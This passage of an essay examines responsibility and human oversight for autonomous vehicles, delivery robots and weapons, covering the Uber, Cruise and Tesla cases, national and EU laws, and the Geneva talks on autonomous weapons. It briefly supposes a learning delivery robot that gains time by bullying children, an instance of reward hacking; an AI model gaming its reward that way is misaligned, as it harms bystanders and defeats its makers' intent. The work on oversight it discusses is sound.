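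The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and determined only 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. By then braking couldn't prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver to act. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and had looked down about six seconds before the impact and up one second before it.

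The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It also found many problems at Uber. The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had no safety division. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). A camera recorded the safety driver, but managers rarely checked the footage, and the company had rewarded her for her performance a few months before the crash.

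The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. But the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over the Uber crash in Tempe. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, for an undisclosed sum, and a county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal charges. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

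The Uber case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Research on complacency helps explain why people stop watching a machine that usually works, but the safety driver chose to stream a show, and she had a clear view and a working brake pedal. She had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island and deserved some blame. Elish's idea better fits the treatment of Uber's managers, who had removed the second driver and neglected the camera footage but faced no charges. Proving that any one manager committed a crime is much harder than showing a jury a video of the driver looking at her phone.

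### What Cruise told the regulators

The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco in October 2023 had no safety driver to blame. The human driver who had first hit her fled. At a meeting with regulators the next day, Cruise employees played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the employees had expected the video to show regulators what happened without an explanation, and that a bad internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing all of it clearly. The firm criticised the company's leadership and judgement but didn't find that anyone had intended to deceive the regulators. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging too.

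Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines, all for failing to disclose information: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

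Kiener's view that a company can owe an explanation without being at fault fits this case well. Cruise might have had a good defence for the crash itself, since another driver had thrown the woman in front of its car, but it had no such defence for leaving the dragging out of its report. An incomplete report is also much easier for a regulator to prove than a careless decision about software, which may be one reason the fines concerned the report.

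The consequences went beyond the fines. Cruise's chief executive resigned within two months of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. But no court decided whether Cruise's engineers were careless in designing the car to pull over after a collision without checking for someone underneath.

### A jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot required the driver to keep watching the road, but a jury still had to divide fault between a person and a machine's maker, as it would in a case about a driverless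 car.

In August 2025, the jury found that a defect in Autopilot and the driver's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Compensation totaled about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

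The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had three more features:

- It should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one.
- It should have used a camera to check that they were paying attention.
- It should have braked for obstacles outside its lane.

They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which made drivers less attentive. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Tesla, which later blamed the driver, had come close to describing a moral crumple zone.

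Business groups defend Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and the three features weren't standard then. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop for no reason and cause a collision behind it. The groups fear that companies will stop adding safety features if each one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

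This objection is reasonable against the third feature but weaker against the first. A car with satellite navigation can tell roughly what kind of road it is on. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla could therefore foresee this kind of accident, though not the particular driver or phone involved.

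The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But one party can be more at fault without the other being innocent. A court's percentages have to add up to 100 because they are used to divide the damages. As Kiener argued, blame has no such limit, so the driver and the company can both deserve a lot of it.

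The verdict may still be overturned or reduced. A federal judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026), but Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but a limit based on the full $129 million would leave the $200 million punitive award unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

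The Benavides verdict partly supports Awad and Levine's prediction about juries. The jurors blamed the driver more than Tesla, but they still held Tesla responsible. The driver had already settled with the victims, according to *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*, so Tesla was the only party left to punish, which may have influenced the decision. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in other lawsuits over Autopilot crashes in 2023, but three trials are too few to show a general tendency.

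### Is any of these a responsibility gap?

None of the three cases is clearly a responsibility gap. In Tempe, several people may have deserved blame, but prosecutors pursued only the driver. That resembles the problem of many hands, made worse because it was much easier to build a case against the driver than against her managers. In Benavides, the jury found both a driver and a company at fault.

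The dragging in San Francisco comes closest to a case where nobody is to blame. The car met an unusual sequence of events, and its engineers may have been careful. But someone hit by a car can easily end up underneath it, and engineers could have planned for that. A court could have decided whether they were negligent if the case had gone to trial. The woman who was dragged may never find out, but that doesn't mean nobody deserved blame.

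These cases are still a poor test of the argument that no one can fairly be blamed, because there is no public evidence that any of these cars kept learning while it drove. Court cases are also a biased sample, because lawyers look for a defendant who seems to have done something wrong. If careful people built a robot and it killed someone anyway, an insurer might quietly pay the family without a trial.

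Liability was the easiest part to settle, as Danaher expected. Uber and Cruise both paid settlements without a court finding them at fault. A quick settlement can end the search for an explanation, since nobody has to testify. A trial like Benavides takes years, but it forces a company to defend its decisions in public.

How accountable a company was depended on the powers of the agency questioning it. The National Transportation Safety Board could investigate Uber in great detail, but it can only make recommendations. California could take away Cruise's permits, so Cruise had much more to lose by giving regulators a bad answer.

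Driverless taxis have no safety driver, so the nearest person to blame is the remote agent. Suppose the Waymo car in Austin had hit a child after the agent in Michigan answered "No". A recording of that one wrong answer would have made a simple story, like the video of the safety driver in Tempe. But Waymo's cars had already passed school buses illegally many times, so a prosecutor who looked only at the agent would have missed most of what went wrong.

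## What laws require when no one is steering

Traffic law gives drivers many duties, such as holding a licence, obeying signs, stopping for the police and carrying insurance. When a car has no driver, lawmakers must assign each duty to someone else or drop it. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but let it go because, they said, their citation books had no box for a robot.

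### Britain puts companies in the driver's place

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone to watch the road is not autonomous in this sense, and the person watching is still its driver. The Act therefore doesn't rely on sustained vigilance, which people have done poorly at in experiments since Mackworth's clock test.

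Ministers must authorise a self-driving car before anyone can use it as one. A company, probably the carmaker or the software developer, must act as its "authorised self-driving entity" and make sure that it keeps driving safely and legally. Ministers must also write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's published comparisons use a lower standard, the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or tired.

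Some of these cars will still have a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user in charge. If the car breaks the speed limit while she is reading a novel, she commits no offence, because the Act gives her immunity for how the car drives itself. She is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time to prepare, and her immunity normally ends when that time runs out. If she doesn't respond, the car must deal with the situation safely.

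The Act leaves the requirements for each authorisation to set how many seconds are enough. In the experiments, drivers needed far longer to understand the traffic around them than to grab the wheel, which suggests the figure should be generous.

If the car has no user in charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to any problems it detects, though it needn't have someone watching every car. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to falsify or withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously hurt. A company that failed to mention in a crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, as Cruise did, could be prosecuted for that omission alone.

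Under an Act of 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This means an injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to work out which company was at fault.

Most of the scheme is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots under separate permits from spring 2026. The scheme mostly follows the view that whoever deploys the robot should be responsible for it, but it divides the deployer's job between two companies. Each company will have some reason to blame the other if, for example, a taxi blocks an ambulance because its software froze and nobody at the operator noticed.

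### Germany keeps a person, with limited powers

Germany has had a law for cars without drivers since July 2021. The cars may operate only in approved areas, and each must have a human technical supervisor. The supervisor must be able to switch off the car and to approve a manoeuvre when the car can't continue by itself.

The car must suggest the manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to judge it. For example, if a lorry has broken down ahead, the car might propose crossing a solid line, and she approves or refuses. She must also act on warnings about the car's condition, and contact the passengers if the car has put itself into a minimal risk condition. She doesn't have to watch the car the rest of the time.

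German law also partly settles who should have the final say. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must reject it and go into a minimal risk condition. Neither the supervisor nor the software may send the car past an obstacle if the other has rejected the manoeuvre for good reason. But the car can reject a dangerous manoeuvre only if its software detects the danger, so this rule might not have helped with the school bus in Austin.

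The 2022 ordinance that fills in the details requires anyone doing the job to have a driving licence and an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification. An engineer probably understands the car's limits better than most people, but it is less clear that she will be quicker to notice a child behind a van at the end of a long shift.

The car's keeper, normally the company that runs it, pays for injuries without anyone having to prove fault. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million, twice the usual amount. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can be personally liable if she was negligent. Germany therefore requires human oversight and limits built into the car, and makes the keeper pay for injuries. This combination seems sensible because any one of these measures can easily fail.

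### California sends the ticket to the company

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, a term that in California also covers companies, such as Waymo, that fit self-driving technology to cars made by others. The company must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

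The notice isn't a fine, but the department can use it as a reason to investigate the company or restrict its permit, which could cost the company far more than any traffic ticket. This makes some sense for a fleet, because a human driver might drive better after getting a ticket, while a robot will make the same illegal turn until somebody changes its software. How well the notices work depends on what the department does with them.

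In California, the department's revised regulations also set qualifications for remote drivers, who can drive the car from a distance, and remote assistants, who only advise it. Companies must connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds. In an emergency, officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

These time limits address real failures, such as the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout. But they govern only how quickly someone answers, and the agent in the Austin case could have met any time limit and still been wrong.

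Victims in California mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Companies must show they can pay at least $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means. California therefore leans towards holding the deployer accountable, and its rules are more specific than Britain's or Germany's about how fast a company must respond.

### A supervisor who can only stop, start and move to safety

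None of these road laws was written for a small robot on a pavement. The European Union would normally class the delivery robot as machinery, along with driverless tractors and warehouse trucks. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow a 2006 directive, which has no special rules for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery.

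Where relevant, the regulation requires a "supervisory function" that lets a distant supervisor receive information from the machine. The only commands it may allow are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working.

This resembles the case of the worker with four commands in the argument from Ashby's law, except that legislators have chosen the limit deliberately. They expect the machine to handle the variety of situations in a field or a warehouse, and they don't want a person in an office overriding its protective devices. In their view, control lies in built-in limits, with a supervisor added for cases where stopping the machine helps.

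The regulation requires that the supervisor receive information that gives her a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alerts her to dangers that require her to step in. This is an ambitious requirement, because a machine that has mistaken a child for a bollard can't alert her to the child. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active, but the function can be active while the supervisor is asleep. The regulation also allows supervision that isn't permanent and sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

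The regulation sets specific rules for machines that learn. They mustn't act outside their defined task and area of movement, they must record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The robot that edged towards the girl could have satisfied the first rule, because it was delivering groceries on its usual pavement. The records would have helped after the accident. To prevent it, the manufacturer would have had to consider before the sale what the robot might learn to do around children if it was rewarded for saving time. The regulation does require manufacturers to assess the risks of behaviour that develops later.

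### Article 14 and the robots it leaves out

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is going wrong, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its recommendations, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

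Article 14 comes closest of these laws to requiring oversight by a person, but it covers few of the robots people argue about. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, which lawmakers are supposed to align with the Act later. An amendment agreed in 2026 also leaves AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, so Article 14 may have little direct effect on the delivery robot.

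The amendment also postponed the duty, which was due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could set a high standard for oversight, but the Act doesn't say how to measure it. The next article requires providers to state how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, but nothing comparable applies to the overseer. A company would have to publish how often its software misses a fault, but wouldn't have to find out how often the person checking the software does. Providers must test their systems against metrics they choose beforehand, and a careful provider could include the overseer in those tests. Technical standards may eventually provide a measure. Until then, a company could point to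 a stop button, a training certificate and a name on a rota as evidence of effective oversight.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to people the system has hurt.

### The maker pays for what the robot learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Robots that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules, which date from 1985.

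Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if a new robot edged towards a girl and she broke her ankle, her parents could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. They would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive counts software as a product. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

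The directive deals quite directly with the problem Matthias raised. According to its introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the fault appeared only after the sale if the cause was software still under its control or a missing safety update.

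The parents might still struggle to prove what happened inside a neural network. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the parents show that their claim is likely right.

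A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Showing that the company's own engineers did not foresee the defect is not enough. Researchers have known for years that learning machines find unwelcome shortcuts to a reward, so the defence would probably fail for a robot that bullies children to save time.

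The directive makes the maker pay, which doesn't quite match the view that the deployer is responsible. If the grocery shop only rents the robot, the parents need national law to claim from the shop. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, including cases against users, but withdrew it in 2025. If the delivery company substantially changes the software itself, it can become liable as a manufacturer, though none of these rules decide whether anyone deserves blame.

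### What "appropriate" human judgment means in the US

For weapons, the best-known national rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it does not promise to keep a human in the loop, although people sometimes read it that way.

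American officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. A person has no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles, but might have time when an aircraft is searching for vehicles. The human judgment can come earlier, when someone chooses the weapon, the area and the kind of target, much as Wood argues in his defence of weapons that nobody can recall.

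The Pentagon's directive requires an autonomous weapon to work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Operators must be trained and able to understand the controls.

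The directive relies mainly on limits, testing, and commanders who answer for how they use the weapon. It doesn't give victims a right to sue. A state that violates the laws of war may owe compensation, but if a weapon hits a family's house by mistake, the family will rarely find a court that can make the state pay.

### Three years of drafting in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on what an agreement might contain. They had to decide by consensus, so any member could block a sentence in the text.

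The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and set out how states should secure it. A responsible chain of command would assess the legal questions. The people using a weapon would limit its targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable itself. The weapon would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission, including by learning during an attack. These measures were a fairly practical version of meaningful human control, though the draft did not use the word "meaningful".

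The group dropped much of the detail before adopting its report on 4 September 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (한겨레21, 2026) compared the report with a June draft and found that the final text no longer required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what the weapons do. The group had also removed the limit on the number of attacks, the rule against a weapon changing its own mission, and a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

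Some of the objections were serious. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainability" were unclear, and Türkiye argued that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for that. Israel also argued that the laws of war require a reasonable estimate of harm based on the information available before an attack, because surprises are common in battle. The United States considered the ban on unpredictable effects redundant, since another clause already required lawful use. Austria was baffled by objections to a clause that had been in the draft for so long.

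NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, attributes the weaker draft mostly to the American and Russian delegations. It says they spent about 15 hours on the changes in private and also removed a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. The debates 한겨레21 describes suggest several other countries also wanted a weaker text.

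Even the order of the words caused a dispute. The June draft referred to "human judgement and control", and the final report has "control and human judgement". Pakistan explained judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and control as the power to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing the attack. If "human" describes only the judgement, someone could argue that a machine may supply the control. In its statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged attaching "human" to both words for much the same reason.

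Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. The second point seems right, since the draft had never required such control. If the first is also right, the phrase would add very little to existing law.

Under the provisions that survived, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human command, restrict their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop them where feasible, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. People can't transfer responsibility to a machine. But "where feasible" allows for an anti-tank weapon that no one can call back after a ceasefire. The provisions rely mostly on limits chosen before an attack and on commanders who answer for them.

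### Whether to have a treaty at all

In November 2026 the convention's members endorsed the expert group's work and gave the group until 2028 to draft an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". They did not use the word "negotiate" in their decision. The group must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

The United States wanted a document with no legal force. According to 日本時事新聞, the US argued that states could apply such a document at once and revise it as technology changes, and that nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary. The US also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029.

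Russia holds that existing law covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said human control was important for obeying the laws of war, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it. He saw no convincing case for preventive bans and thought the weapons could make war less harmful.

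Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a treaty. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Their side's main argument, according to the legal news site Jurist, is that the laws of war weren't designed for automated decisions about targets. Austria also warned in September that without a treaty, each country would interpret the law differently. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The committee chair's compromise would have given negotiators 15 days a year and a deadline of 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference kept the deadline but allowed only ten days a year.

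The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty whose prohibitions go beyond those laws. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow attacks on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, and a weapon launched at noon may not detect the change.

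The American argument for flexibility is good for technical details like testing methods, which a treaty could fix too early. It is weaker against the ban the Red Cross proposes, because a wounded soldier's right not to be attacked doesn't depend on how sensors improve. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. In October a United Nations committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, but the United States, Russia and Israel voted against. A treaty without them would not cover some of the most important users of these weapons. A voluntary text that they accept could still be too vague to change what they do.

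### A duty to oversee, without a test

Nearly all these rules give a person something to do, but they differ in how anyone would find out whether she can do it.

| Rule | What the person must be able to do | What shows that she can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, user in charge | Take over when the car asks | A long enough warning, with no figure in the Act |
| Germany | Approve a manoeuvre or switch off the car | Technical qualifications and a driving licence |
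| California | Answer emergency services | A 30-second limit |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Stop or start the machine, or move it to safety | Requirements for her display and controls, but no test of her |
| EU AI Act | Understand, override and stop the system | Competence and training, with no required score |
| US weapons directive | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Training and realistic tests of the weapon |
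| Geneva text | Exercise "control and human judgement" | No agreed measure |

The missing test matters most where a law depends on the supervisor to prevent harm. Britain needs one less because its Act requires the car to be safe when nobody is watching, and an insurer pays if it isn't. Under Article 14, a company could satisfy an inspector with an overseer who approves everything.

EU aviation security rules already provide for testing people who watch for rare events. Software inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage and records whether airport screeners notice them. A regulator could similarly require a robot company to insert recorded faults into its supervisors' ordinary work and report how many they catch, how long they take, and how both change towards the end of a shift. The company would have to make sure that a supervisor's response to a recorded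 fault didn't affect a real robot, for example by stopping it on a level crossing.
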